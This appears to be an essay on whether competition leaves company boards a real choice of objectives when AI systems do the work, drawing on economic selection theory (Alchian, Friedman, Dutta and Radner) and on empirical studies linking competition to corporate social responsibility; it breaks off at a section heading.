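# Whether competition leaves humans any real choice of goals when AI does the work

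## What it means to set a goal under competition

Firms, armies and governments are giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems more of the work of pursuing their goals. One way to divide this work is for humans to choose an organisation's goals and AI systems to decide how to achieve them. How much the human role matters depends partly on competition. Firms compete for customers and capital, and states compete for security and influence. An organisation whose goals take more resources to pursue than its rivals' goals may fall behind until it changes its goals or disappears.

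Suppose the board of a hearing aid company chooses the company's objective and leaves everything else to AI systems, which design the devices, set prices, buy parts and run the advertising. The board would like as many people with hearing loss as possible to be able to afford a device. The AI systems try to do what the board wants, which researchers call intent alignment. Suppose also that its rivals pursue profit with equally good AI systems, and that any objective except profit would bankrupt the company.

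The board can still vote on the company's goals. No AI has disobeyed it, and no manager has secretly worked around it. But if the board votes for anything other than profit, the company fails, rivals take its customers, and the market carries on much as before. This is an extreme case, and we need evidence to tell how close real markets come to it. To judge that evidence, we need to be clear about what counts as a goal, who has authority over it, and what a real choice would look like.

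### Objectives, constraints and strategies

An objective is the end an organisation acts for. *Organizational goals*, the introduction to a journal issue on the aims of businesses, describes such ends as desired outcomes that guide action and help people appraise performance, and distinguishes them from measurable targets. A constraint is a condition the organisation must meet whatever its objective, such as obeying the law or paying its suppliers. A strategy is how it pursues the objective within its constraints. The hearing-aid company's objective is affordable hearing, one constraint is earning enough to stay open, and one strategy might be to sell a cheap model through pharmacies.

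A company can treat profit as its objective or as a constraint on pursuing something else. Let π(x) be the profit from plan x, and let m be the least profit the company needs to survive. A board with objective U will choose the plan that scores highest on U among those with π(x) ≥ m. If many plans meet this constraint, a board that cares about affordability and a board that cares about prestige will run very different companies. Competition lowers π(x) for most plans, or raises m when investors can earn more elsewhere. If only one plan still meets the constraint, every board has to choose it, whatever its objective.

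Suppose a device sells for $500 and costs $450 to make, and the company's backers need $20 on each sale to keep financing it. That leaves $30 per device for discounts to poor customers. Economists and management scholars call such a surplus organizational slack, meaning resources beyond the minimum an organization needs to survive. If rivals cut the market price to $470, the $30 is gone, and there is no longer any practical difference between the board that wanted affordability and the board that wanted profit.

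Whether something is an objective or a strategy also depends on whose viewpoint is taken. The TheorizeIt wiki entry *Administrative behavior, theory of* summarises the organisation theorist Herbert Simon's view that goals form chains of means and ends, in which each goal is an end for the levels below it and a means for the levels above. For example, selling through pharmacies is a strategy to a company's board and a goal to its sales department. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, sort goals into operational, tactical and strategic ones, with ideals above them all, and add that a goal's category depends on the viewpoint. Hiring one more driver is an operational matter for a delivery company, while taking the job may be a strategic decision for the driver.

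A board that "sets the goal and leaves the rest to AI" therefore still leaves some goals to the AI. An AI system told to make hearing aids affordable has to decide for whom, in which countries and at what quality, and each of those decisions sets a lower-level goal. The board's objective may itself be only a means to an end for the pension funds that own the shares. A claim that competition has fixed "the goal" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which level of goal it refers to.

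TheorizeIt's entry also includes Simon's point that people can check a choice of means against experience, while only fiat or agreement can validate a choice of ends. Competition complicates this because bankruptcy can remove the people who hold an end without showing that the end was bad.

### Formal, real and nominal authority

Someone can have the right to decide without having effective control over what happens, for reasons unrelated to competition. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control real authority. In their example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

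In their model a principal, the party on whose behalf someone else acts, has formal authority over the choice of a project. An agent looks for projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e, and each can raise the probability by spending more effort. An informed principal picks her favourite, worth B to her. An uninformed principal accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because a choice of her own might turn out worse. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect

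EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The second term is the part of the principal's return that comes from rubber-stamping the agent's proposals. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, she does this 72 per cent of the time, although she could always overrule the agent.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal's gain from a little more supervision is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.9, that gain falls from B when the agent knows nothing to a tenth of B when the agent always knows the answer. Applied to AI, this means that a board has least reason to look closely when its systems are competent and mostly share its aims. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) extends Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority from people to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still give final approval. Park adds that the vendor's training limits which recommendations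 the system will give. A company can rewrite its prompts and workflows, but it cannot relax limits that the vendor has built into the AI.

In all these cases, real authority depends on information, so a principal who learns enough can take it back. But even if the hearing-aid board read every report, understood every plan and commanded perfectly obedient machines, it would still find that only one plan keeps the company in business. Nobody in the company, including the managers, has real authority over the objective, and neither does the AI or the vendor. Formal authority that no longer affects outcomes is called nominal authority. The gradual disempowerment thesis of 2025 holds that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step without any AI seizing power. It is partly a warning about the spread of nominal authority.

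### Control and foregone conclusions

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Most writing on loss of control to AI concerns whether humans can restrain the machines. Under this definition, people who can restrain every machine can still lose control if they lose the ability to choose their goals.

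Chin and colleagues use the phrase about foregone conclusions narrowly, to rule out goals that come about without anyone acting. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever people do, so humanity does not control the sunrise by wishing for it. Profit in a hard market is different, because the company has to work for it and may fail. Calling an objective a foregone conclusion because rivals dictate it therefore extends the phrase from goals whose achievement is settled in advance to goals whose selection is. Chin and colleagues leave the interaction of several strategic agents largely to further work, so the extension does not contradict them, but it needs its own defence.

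Two other parts of their framework provide some of that defence. One is that goals must be plausibly attainable. They note that in social, political and economic settings, this depends on who the actor is and what resources it has, as well as on the laws of physics. An objective fails this requirement if pursuing it would ruin the company before it succeeded, and rivals can make more and more objectives fail.

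Being in control is different from being in control of a particular goal. In the paper's notation, f(g, s) = yes when an actor has a plausible goal g and a system s that can reliably reach it. If g is fixed, the actor needs only a good enough system, but if g can vary, the actor must also be free to set the goal. A board with excellent AI and no alternative to profit is in control of the goal of profit, but not in control in the wider sense. Buying better AI wouldn't change that, because it improves only s.

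Boards can also give up their choice of goals when nobody forces them to. Chin and colleagues describe organisations that take their stated objectives from AI-generated strategic plans, which tend to favour quantities such as revenue growth, cost reduction and market share because those are easy to measure. From outside, such a company may look just like one that competition has left with no choice. The first company could recover its choice by having its board set high-level goals again and limiting AI to an advisory role, as Chin and colleagues suggest, but this would not help the second.

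### Discretion and how to test for it

*Managerial Discretion*, a review of management research by Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), defines managerial discretion as the latitude of action available to a decision maker in a given situation. That latitude depends on the industry, the organisation and the leader. A firm with cash reserves and unused borrowing capacity can try more things, and some executives see options that others miss. The review also found that few studies had tried to validate the concept and that most measured it only by features of the industry, so a finding of "high discretion" often describes a market more than anything its managers did.

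Latitude of action is too broad a notion for this question, because a manager may be free to choose among a hundred strategies but not the goals they serve. Sreekumar's thesis follows Shen and Cho (2005) in separating latitude of objectives from latitude of action. From here on, "discretion" means the range of objectives and strategies that an actor can pursue and still survive. This definition excludes the freedom to fail because a board that chooses ruin, even for honourable reasons, can set no more goals.

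Whether an actor really set a goal then comes down to three tests.

Whether an actor could have chosen a different goal and survived depends on the period considered, because a company with large reserves can sell at a loss for years. It also depends on whether the actor is the company or its board, because the company may survive a hostile takeover in which the bidder keeps the factories running but replaces the board and drops the board's objective.

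One test of whether a company has a real choice of goals is whether a different goal would have led to different outcomes. A board may be free to declare any of five missions and still change nothing if its AI systems produce the same plan under each. In experiments comparing an open-weight model before and after the developer's alignment training, Park found the trained version much less able to shift its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to. A company that changes its priorities may therefore keep getting the old advice. The test also depends on whose outcomes count. If the company stops selling a harmful product and a rival sells it to the same customers, the decision may have changed little beyond the company itself.

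Chin and colleagues treat re-setting goals as part of setting them, and they list ways AI can hinder this. An organisation may have paid so much for a system built around one goal that it will not replace the system, or it may have automated a process so fully that it cannot practically stop it. Aghion and Tirole analyse a related case, in which a principal lets an agent go ahead but can reverse the decision at a cost c, and does so only when more than c is at stake. Their examples are the impeachment of a president and the takeover of a firm. The right to revise a decision therefore loses value as c rises, even if no one abolishes the right. Chin and colleagues recount that the payments company Klarna cut its workforce after giving much of its customer service to AI, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna was changing its strategy, and people were available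 to hire. The cost may be much higher for a firm that wants to change its objective after its competitors have pulled ahead.

The answers can differ for the same company. The hearing-aid board fails the survival test even if its AI would faithfully carry out any objective. A monopolist's board with an inflexible AI system passes the survival test but may fail the outcomes test. Early entrants to a new market may have a wide choice of goals for a year and be unable to change them afterwards.

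### Three positions

Organisation theorists have long disputed how far organisations choose their own course. *Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) listed among the field's unsettled questions whether intractable constraints in the environment determine organisational life or managers create it through strategic choices. Three positions on the choice of ends need to be tested against the evidence.

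On the most pessimistic view, competition leaves no choice of goals. Organisations that do worse than their rivals on some criterion shrink, fail or are taken over, whatever they intended. This competitive selection leaves only organisations that act as if the criterion were their goal. The view loosely resembles population ecology, the school of Hannan and Freeman, which Wangrow and colleagues summarise as the view that organisations are inertial and limited by internal and external pressures. The resemblance is only loose because many of those pressures, such as sunk investment in plant, do not come from rivals. If the pessimistic view is right, organisations whose goals put them at a competitive disadvantage should be scarce wherever competition is strong, and should become scarcer as it grows.

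A more moderate position is that competition leaves a limited choice of goals. Hambrick and Finkelstein introduced the concept of managerial discretion in 1987 partly to reconcile population ecology with the opposing school of strategic choice, and they treated constraint as a matter of degree. On this view, organisations with different goals can survive side by side, and the range of goals should grow or shrink with the organisations' slack. The dispute is then about how much choice competition leaves and whether AI changes that amount.

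Competition may also move the choice to another level. No single maker of hearing aids can afford to offer a cheap model at a loss, but a law can require every maker to offer one, and then no maker loses customers to a rival that refuses. The companies have as little choice as before, but the legislature has chosen for them. This possibility fits the conclusion of Chin and colleagues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. It also bears on another question that Astley and Van de Ven listed, whether an organisation's environment is just an aggregate of organisations under external economic forces or a collectivity with social and political forces of its own. If this position is right, the aims that companies act on should shift together when the rules change. However, the legislature has to pass the same tests as the board, and it may have rivals too. If hearing-aid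 makers can move to a country without the law, lawmakers could still vote but have little real choice.

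## How markets select among firms with different objectives

The view that competition leaves organisations no choice of goals comes largely from a mid-twentieth-century dispute among economists. The standard textbook assumption was that firms maximise profit, but researchers who studied how managers made decisions found little sign of it. Some economists answered that managers' intentions hardly matter, because markets remove firms that behave unprofitably. How free firms are to pursue other objectives then depends on which firms the market removes, and economists disagree widely about that.

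### Alchian's survival test

Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), began with a manager choosing between plans. Suppose one plan has a higher average return but a wider range of outcomes, so it could bring a larger profit or a larger loss than the other. Nobody can know in advance which plan will earn more, so in Alchian's view the manager can't choose between them just by trying to maximise profit.

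Profit can still determine which firms survive, because firms that make losses disappear whatever the reasons behind their decisions. Alchian wrote, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability."

Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations were on another road, the surviving traffic would be there instead, even if every driver had taken the same route as before. In the same way, an economist can predict that higher wages will leave an industry with firms that use less labour, even if every manager says that wages do not affect hiring.

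Long survival is therefore weak evidence of good judgement or of any particular aim. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If heirs took over, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

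Because real managers do more than guess, Alchian added imitation and innovation to his account. Managers copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up, and sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. Competition can select only among plans that firms have tried, which may not include the best possible one.

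For a board with its own objective, Alchian's test works like the minimum-profit constraint π(x) ≥ m. How hard it is to meet depends on the company's rivals, because a company profits by doing better than its actual competitors, not an ideal firm. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. If all the makers of hearing aids are badly run, a slightly better one can afford a lot of charity. Under perfect competition, making any profit would require making the maximum profit, but Alchian called perfect competition "a very implausible assumption".

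### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's objections

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay on the methods of economics, where he defended the assumption of profit maximisation against the objection that managers do not think that way. He argued that a firm will prosper and grow when its decisions match those of a well-informed profit maximiser, even if they result from habit or chance. Otherwise it will lose resources and survive only with outside money. He concluded that economists may predict behaviour as if firms maximised their returns. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal issue on strategy, calls this the extreme form of an argument that Alchian had put much more mildly. Rosolino Candela, writing on Econlib, argues that later economists interpreted Alchian in light of Friedman's essay and so credited Alchian with an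 "as if" thesis that he never held.

Alchian's account leaves firms more choice of goals than Friedman's, because it lets any profitable firm survive. In Friedman's, the survivors all behave as though they had the same objective, so a board that sincerely pursued affordability would either end up acting as a profit-seeking board would or go under.

In 1951, Stephen Enke offered an argument linking Alchian's claim to Friedman's. He argued that when firms actively compete, only those whose plans are close to the best possible can earn even the normal profit they need to survive (Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Isolated monopolies would not face this pressure.

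Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined Friedman's claim with simple models of an evolving industry. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter's critique as an attempt to identify when selection of maximisers could occur at all.

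One of Winter's objections was that profitable behaviour becomes more common only if firms keep doing what made them successful or other firms copy it accurately. Suppose a firm picks its prices at random, happens to hit the most profitable ones, and expands. If it picks at random again next year, the firm will be bigger but the good prices will not have spread. In biology, genes carry traits from one generation to the next. Firms rely on habits, written procedures and imitation, and a company may copy a successful rival's advertising when the real cause of the rival's success was its factory.

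Another objection was that selection is weak where competition is weak. The only seller in a town can waste money or give it away for decades because it has no rival to take its customers. Size can offer similar protection. *Evolutionary Logics* describes work by Barnett in which institutional advantages keep large organisations alive even when they are weak competitors, while small organisations have to compete well to survive.

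### A model in which profit maximisers fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modeled a firm that has uncertain earnings and can be bankrupted by a run of losses. An entrepreneur raises money from investors. Part of it may go on unrecoverable start-up costs, and the rest forms a reserve, y. In the simplest version, yearly earnings vary at random around an average of m, with variance s. Earnings add to the reserve, and payments to the entrepreneur and investors reduce it. The firm fails when the reserve reaches zero.

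Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all these payments, with later ones discounted at the interest rate. They do not use earnings, because a firm could maximise expected earnings by never paying anything out. They also assume decreasing returns, so a firm cannot profit from growing without limit.

Under these assumptions, a profit maximiser builds up its reserve only to a certain ceiling. Below the ceiling, a dollar kept in the firm is worth more than a dollar paid out, because it makes bankruptcy less likely. At the ceiling the two are worth the same, so the firm pays out everything above it. Because the reserve never exceeds the ceiling, a run of losses long enough to bankrupt the firm is certain to occur in finite time.

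Now suppose an entrepreneur pays out a fixed amount w each year, with w less than m. In good times the reserve can grow without limit, and the probability that the firm never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s).

For example, if a company earns an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent, Dutta and Radner's formulas give a profit maximiser's ceiling of about $36 million. A company with the same earnings that starts with $36 million and pays out $8 million a year has about a 76 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

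Investors will finance this second kind of company only if it pays them the market rate of return. If a firm could pay investors 12 per cent by maximising profit, and the market rate is 8 per cent, the entrepreneur can offer 8 and use the difference to build reserves or pursue some other aim. Firms with this kind of surplus exist in the model if potential returns vary enough from firm to firm, or if there are no unrecoverable start-up costs. As long as each new generation includes some firms that may last for ever, the ones that do last accumulate while profit maximisers keep failing, so the profit maximisers' share of all firms tends to zero even as new firms enter.

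Dutta and Radner find that the market selection argument holds only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. In that case, investors can get the highest possible return elsewhere, so no entrepreneur has money left over for goals other than profit.

The model's long-run outcome can take centuries to arrive. With the numbers above, a profit maximiser with a full reserve has an expected life of about 620 years. Some fixed-payout companies fail early, before their reserves have grown, so for more than a century the profit maximiser is more likely than a fixed-payout company to still be in business. Doubling the standard deviation of earnings cuts the profit maximiser's expected life to about 120 years, which is still longer than most technologies stay profitable.

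Dutta and Radner also leave out takeovers, though they accept that the threat of one might stop a company from piling up cash, depending on how much a takeover costs. They mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim at survival eventually far outnumber profit maximisers, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. The number of surviving firms can therefore be a poor guide to which objectives direct most of an economy's resources.

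### Changing prices and well-informed investors

Even without random losses, profit maximisers need not take over. In work that Blume and Easley survey, Richard Nelson and Winter showed that they do take over if firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices stay fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. Under those conditions, one way of running a firm is always the most profitable, and firms that use it grow fastest. But in a whole economy, prices change as firms grow. A method that relies on cheap steel may be the most profitable while few firms use it, then lose its advantage as more firms adopt it and push up the price of steel.

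Blume and Easley (2002) found that if the economy settles into a steady state, only profit maximisers persist. But it may never settle, because which firms are most profitable depends on how much capital each firm has. The ranking can therefore keep changing, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Capital markets can select for profit-maximising firms immediately, but only under demanding conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event, and investors must maximise expected utility and have correct expectations. Such investors would not finance a firm that did not maximise profit, so it would never produce anything. Investors with mistaken expectations may finance such a firm, and its survival then depends on whether they keep their wealth.

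With complete markets and equally patient investors, those with correct beliefs eventually hold all the wealth. They may lose it when markets are incomplete, because overoptimistic investors can push asset prices so high that well-informed investors sensibly save less, which shrinks their share of wealth.

Someone usually has to pay for an objective other than profit. In Dutta and Radner's model, the entrepreneur pays out of the surplus from a technology that others cannot immediately copy. Blume and Easley's investors have no reason to pay, because they want only returns. A foundation with accurate forecasts might still accept a lower return to keep hearing aids affordable. It could keep the hearing-aid company open, but its fund would usually grow more slowly than other investors' funds.

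### When rivalry rewards a different objective

So far, firms with other objectives have survived despite the profits they give up. But when only a few firms compete, a firm can sometimes earn more profit by committing to a goal other than profit. Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) developed models of strategic delegation, in which owners decide what their managers will pursue before the managers compete. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm explain in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* (2017) that owners in these models may profit from hiring a manager whose contract or personal motives differ from profit maximisation.

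Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. The firms choose their outputs at the same time. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and expects firm 2 to make q₂, it expects a profit of (60 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, which is highest at q₁ = (60 − q₂)/2. Firm 2 makes the same calculation, so each produces 20 units. The price is then 60, and each firm makes a profit of 400.

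Firm 1's owner now pays the manager partly on profit and partly on sales revenue. If profit has weight α and revenue has weight 1 − α, the manager acts as if a unit cost 40α, because costs count only in the profit part. With α at 0.625, this perceived cost is 25, and the manager chooses q₁ = (75 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's manager sees that firm 1 will produce a lot and cuts output to 15, while firm 1 makes 30. The price falls to 55. Each unit still costs 40, so firm 1 earns a profit of 15 × 30 = 450, and firm 2 earns 15 × 15 = 225.

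Firm 2's owner can use the same kind of contract. If firm 2's manager acts as if the unit cost were z, firm 1's owner does best with a contract that makes firm 1's manager act as if it were (140 − z)/4. Neither owner wants to change contracts when both managers act as if the unit cost were 28, which happens when each contract gives revenue 30 per cent of the weight.

| Unit cost on which managers act (firm 1, firm 2) | Output | Price | Profit |
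|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 20, 20 | 60 | 400, 400 |
| 25, 40 | 30, 15 | 55 | 450, 225 |
| 28, 28 | 24, 24 | 52 | 288, 288 |
| 40, 28 | 16, 28 | 56 | 256, 448 |

Both owners would be better off if both managers pursued only profit. But if just one owner goes back to a pure profit contract, that owner earns 256 instead of 288. Competition here forces both firms to adopt an objective other than profit, which leaves them worse off, although their customers pay less.

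The owners still want profit, but competition has changed the goal they give their managers. The strategy depends on commitment, because firm 2 cuts its output only if its manager knows about firm 1's contract and believes firm 1's owner will not quietly change it. An owner who delegated to an AI system would have the same incentive, provided rivals could see and trust the system's instructions.

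Planer-Friedrich and Sahm apply this idea to corporate social responsibility. Each firm in their model maximises π + θCS, where π is its profit, CS is consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay), and θ is the weight the firm gives to consumers. The owners care only about profit, but they choose θ before the firms compete, and in equilibrium they choose a positive θ however many firms there are. With two identical firms, θ is about 0.22, output is 17 per cent higher than if both firms ignored consumers, and each firm's profit is 23 per cent lower.

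The model also has an evolutionary interpretation, in which nobody chooses θ for strategic reasons. Firms differ in how much they care about consumers, rivals respond to those differences, and the more profitable types spread, so the same positive θ prevails. Selection by profit can therefore produce firms that do not maximise profit, contrary to what Friedman expected.

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm give the drug company GlaxoSmithKline as an example of strategic social responsibility. In 2012 the company created a unit for the least developed countries and based the unit's incentives on sales volume instead of profit. It charged much lower prices in those countries, hoping to gain market share, and other drug companies followed.

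This kind of concern for consumers has narrow limits. The equilibrium weight on consumers, θ, falls to about 0.09 with ten firms and approaches zero as the number of firms grows. In a market with two firms, a firm with much higher costs than its rival gives consumers no weight. The strategy is also useless when firms selling identical goods compete by setting prices, because a firm would then gain from committing to higher prices, not lower ones.

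Consumers may not even benefit in the long run. Because social responsibility lowers profits, fewer firms can cover their fixed costs. In one of Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's examples, a market that would support four profit-seeking firms supports only two socially responsible ones. The two firms earn more than the four would have, and consumers are worse off.

### A condition, a maximand or neither

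A firm that cannot pay its bills has to close unless somebody subsidises it, but markets force every surviving firm to maximise the same quantity only in special circumstances. That quantity is profit if everyone can copy the best firm at once, or if rivals have cut prices until only one plan still breaks even. Where there are few sellers, it may be a mixture of profit and sales, or of profit and consumer welfare, and the mixture depends on the number of rivals and how they compete.

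Selection may also be too noisy to favour any objective. *Evolutionary Logics* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on skill and on luck that persists from one period to the next. If extreme luck is common enough, the best results come mostly from lucky firms, and selection can favour the less skilled. In such a market, a company with an expensive mission might outlive a thriftier rival because of luck rather than either company's goals.

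The theory therefore does not support the pessimistic view as a general rule. The board of a hearing-aid company can keep affordability as its objective if the company has an advantage that rivals cannot quickly copy, but only while that advantage earns at least as much as pursuing affordability costs.

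## What studies find about competition and managers' freedom

Several researchers have measured corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning what a company does for other people beyond what the law requires, and found that companies facing more competition do more of it. If competition pushed companies towards profit and away from other aims, they should instead do less for their workers, their neighbours and the environment when new rivals arrive. Whether the finding shows that managers can choose their goals depends on whether CSR costs a company money or earns it.

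### Tariff cuts and competition laws

In *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Flammer (2015) studied increases in competition that companies had not caused, using 34 large cuts in US tariffs on manufactured goods from 1992 onwards. Simply comparing competitive industries with sheltered ones could mislead, because executives who plan for the long term may prefer sheltered industries, and some companies may use corporate social responsibility (CSR) to keep rivals out. On average, the tariff fell from 2.6 per cent of the goods' value to 1.3 per cent. Managers noticed the change, though it was only 1.3 percentage points. Affected companies became 38 per cent more likely to discuss growing competition in their annual reports, compared with 7 per cent for similar companies in other industries.

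Flammer matched each of 254 affected companies with an unaffected company of similar size, profitability, debt and past CSR. She measured CSR using ratings from KLD, a firm that advises social investors and credits companies with "strengths" such as good health and safety or union relations. The companies averaged 1.75 strengths before the cuts. Over the next three years, affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than their matches, an increase of 18 to 23 per cent.

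Employees and customers gained most, with about 0.17 and 0.13 extra strengths. The environment gained 0.06, and society at large gained almost nothing. The total effect was about 0.56 strengths in industries that sell to consumers and 0.25 in other industries.

The main weakness is that Flammer counted only strengths. A company that improved its childcare while polluting more would still score higher. The sample is also mostly large companies and includes only those KLD was still rating a year after the tariff cut, so it leaves out any that failed within that year.

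Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied 1,789 manufacturers in 47 countries from 2002 to 2015. They used an index of how strictly each country's laws restrict cartels, mergers and the abuse of dominant positions. When the index rose by one standard deviation, companies' social responsibility scores, which averaged 54, rose by about 5 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

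The increase was 4.4 points for companies with small market shares and 9.8 for those with large ones. This supports the idea that the laws worked by increasing competition, because a ban on abusing a dominant position makes little difference to a company that isn't dominant.

Countries that tighten their competition laws may make other reforms at the same time. Ding and colleagues controlled for changes in financial markets, public institutions and economic freedom, but they could not rule out every other explanation. Their index of laws ends in 2010, so they assumed the laws stayed the same for the last five years of the study. The CSR scores are partly based on what companies publish about themselves, and they rank companies against each other. A company's score can therefore rise because it reports more or because others do worse.

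### Individual companies and whole industries

An industry's total corporate social responsibility (CSR) activity can fall even if competition makes each remaining company do more, because there may be fewer companies. Hawn and Kang studied both company and industry levels in *The Market for Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR)*, and their two methods produced opposite results.

Hawn and Kang first ran regressions on data from 542 US companies for 2002 to 2008. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares and equals 1 for a monopoly. Companies' corporate social responsibility (CSR) scores were on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.45. A company's score was about 0.04 higher when its industry's index was 0.1 lower. Hawn and Kang also tested whether CSR was highest at moderate levels of competition and found no such peak. John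 Campbell had suggested there should be one, because monopolists do not need goodwill and companies with thin margins cannot afford CSR.

They then used the same data to simulate identical firms that choose how much to produce and how much CSR to do. In the simulation, moving from current conditions to perfect competition reduced total CSR in all eleven industries, by amounts ranging from 23 per cent in pharmaceuticals to 88 per cent in computers.

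In the model, customers pay δ more for a firm's product for each unit of CSR it does, and θ less for each unit its rivals do. If a firm sells q units and its CSR costs cs²/2, its most profitable amount of CSR is

s = δq/c.

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) raises the price of every unit a firm sells, so a firm with more sales gains more from it. When rivals enter, each firm sells less, so it does less CSR. But there are more firms, so the industry's total CSR can rise or fall, depending on θ.

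The table below applies Hawn and Kang's equations to invented numbers. Without CSR, the price is 100 minus the industry's output. Producing q units costs a firm q²/2, c is 1, and δ is 1.2.

| Number of firms | CSR per firm, θ = 0 | Industry total, θ = 0 | CSR per firm, θ = 0.8 | Industry total, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| 2 | 46.9 | 93.8 | 34.1 | 68.2 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 113.6 | 6.3 | 62.5 |

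Competition raises an industry's total corporate social responsibility (CSR) if one firm's CSR does not hurt its rivals, but lowers it if that CSR takes enough business from them. Hawn and Kang estimated this effect on rivals (θ) indirectly, without data on how consumers respond, so the size of the fall in their simulation is uncertain.

The two methods also give opposite results for individual companies. In the model, each firm does less CSR as rivals enter, while in the regressions, companies in less concentrated industries do more. Hawn and Kang attribute the difference to the regressions' short time span, since a few years of data capture only small changes in market structure. The results may also differ because the firms in the model are identical, while real companies may use CSR to appeal to different customers.

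### Profitable and costly social spending

Every firm in Hawn and Kang's model engages in corporate social responsibility only to increase its profit. Some real companies do the same. Flammer quotes Jeffrey Immelt, then head of General Electric, as saying of the company's environmental programme that "it was never about corporate social responsibility". If a company protects the environment because customers will pay for it, the spending does not show that the company could have chosen a goal other than profit.

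Suppose a hearing-aid company spends $3 million a year on free repairs, which pay for themselves by bringing in loyal customers. It also gives away $2 million worth of devices a year to people who will never be able to buy one. A tariff cut then brings in foreign rivals. The company raises repair spending to $5 million because its customers can now go elsewhere, and cuts its gifts to $500,000 because its profits have fallen. Its social spending has risen from $5 million to $5.5 million, but it has lost most of its ability to pursue an aim other than profit.

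A company that wants only profit will generally spend on a social programme until another dollar would bring back less than a dollar. Spending more than that loses money, so a company will do it only if it has another aim or misjudges the returns. Competition can raise the amount that is profitable to spend while reducing how much a company can afford to spend beyond it.

Flammer's results partly fit this account. The gains in CSR went mainly to employees and customers, who can reward a company with better work or repeat business, and not to society at large. But CSR for society at large did not fall, so her results do not show that competition drives out costly spending.

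Ding and colleagues found that stricter competition laws raised corporate social responsibility (CSR) in countries where surveys showed more concern for the environment, human rights and having a say at work, but found no reliable effect elsewhere. This suggests that companies were seeking goodwill, although managers in those countries may also have shared the public's values. Companies that had trouble raising money responded less to the laws. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that CSR is an investment that pays off later, but a company would also need spare money to pursue a costly aim for its own sake.

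Flammer argues that the extra CSR was probably profitable. One of her reasons, for which she cites Alchian and Friedman, is that competition is supposed to make companies efficient. That argument cannot help show whether competition lets companies pursue costly aims, because it assumes that competition prevents them from doing so.

Her other evidence is more useful. Margolis and colleagues reviewed many studies and found a small positive link between CSR and financial performance. Flammer studied shareholder votes on CSR proposals that narrowly passed or failed. Companies on either side of a close vote should be similar in other ways, so a later difference in their performance probably comes from the proposal. She found that CSR improved performance. If so, some companies had been doing less CSR than would have maximised their profits, and they could do more while aiming only for profit.

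To show that a company has a real choice of goals, researchers would need to find spending that lowers its profit and show that the company can survive while continuing it. Good candidates would be spending on people who cannot reward the company, or spending that customers never hear about. Researchers would also have to include companies that failed, because studying only survivors could make such spending look safer than it is.

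If two companies have the same customers, costs and access to finance, and both do only profitable CSR, they should do similar amounts of it. A large difference that lasts for years would suggest that they have different aims, or at least different beliefs about what is profitable.

Luth and Schepker (2017), in *Antecedents of corporate social performance*, examined whether companies do more corporate social responsibility (CSR) in industries that give managers more discretion. Social performance was better in fast-changing industries and those with more varied products, and worse in capital-intensive industries. These findings fit the idea that managers do more CSR when they have more freedom. However, CSR is also likely to be more profitable where companies compete by differentiating their products.

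Luth and Schepker's most informative finding is that companies in munificent industries, those with plentiful resources, did more that raters counted as good and more that they counted as harmful. A profitable CSR strategy would not easily explain both. Managers with money to spare may have used it in different ways, but the evidence is about industries and does not show what any manager wanted.

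### Managers protected from takeover

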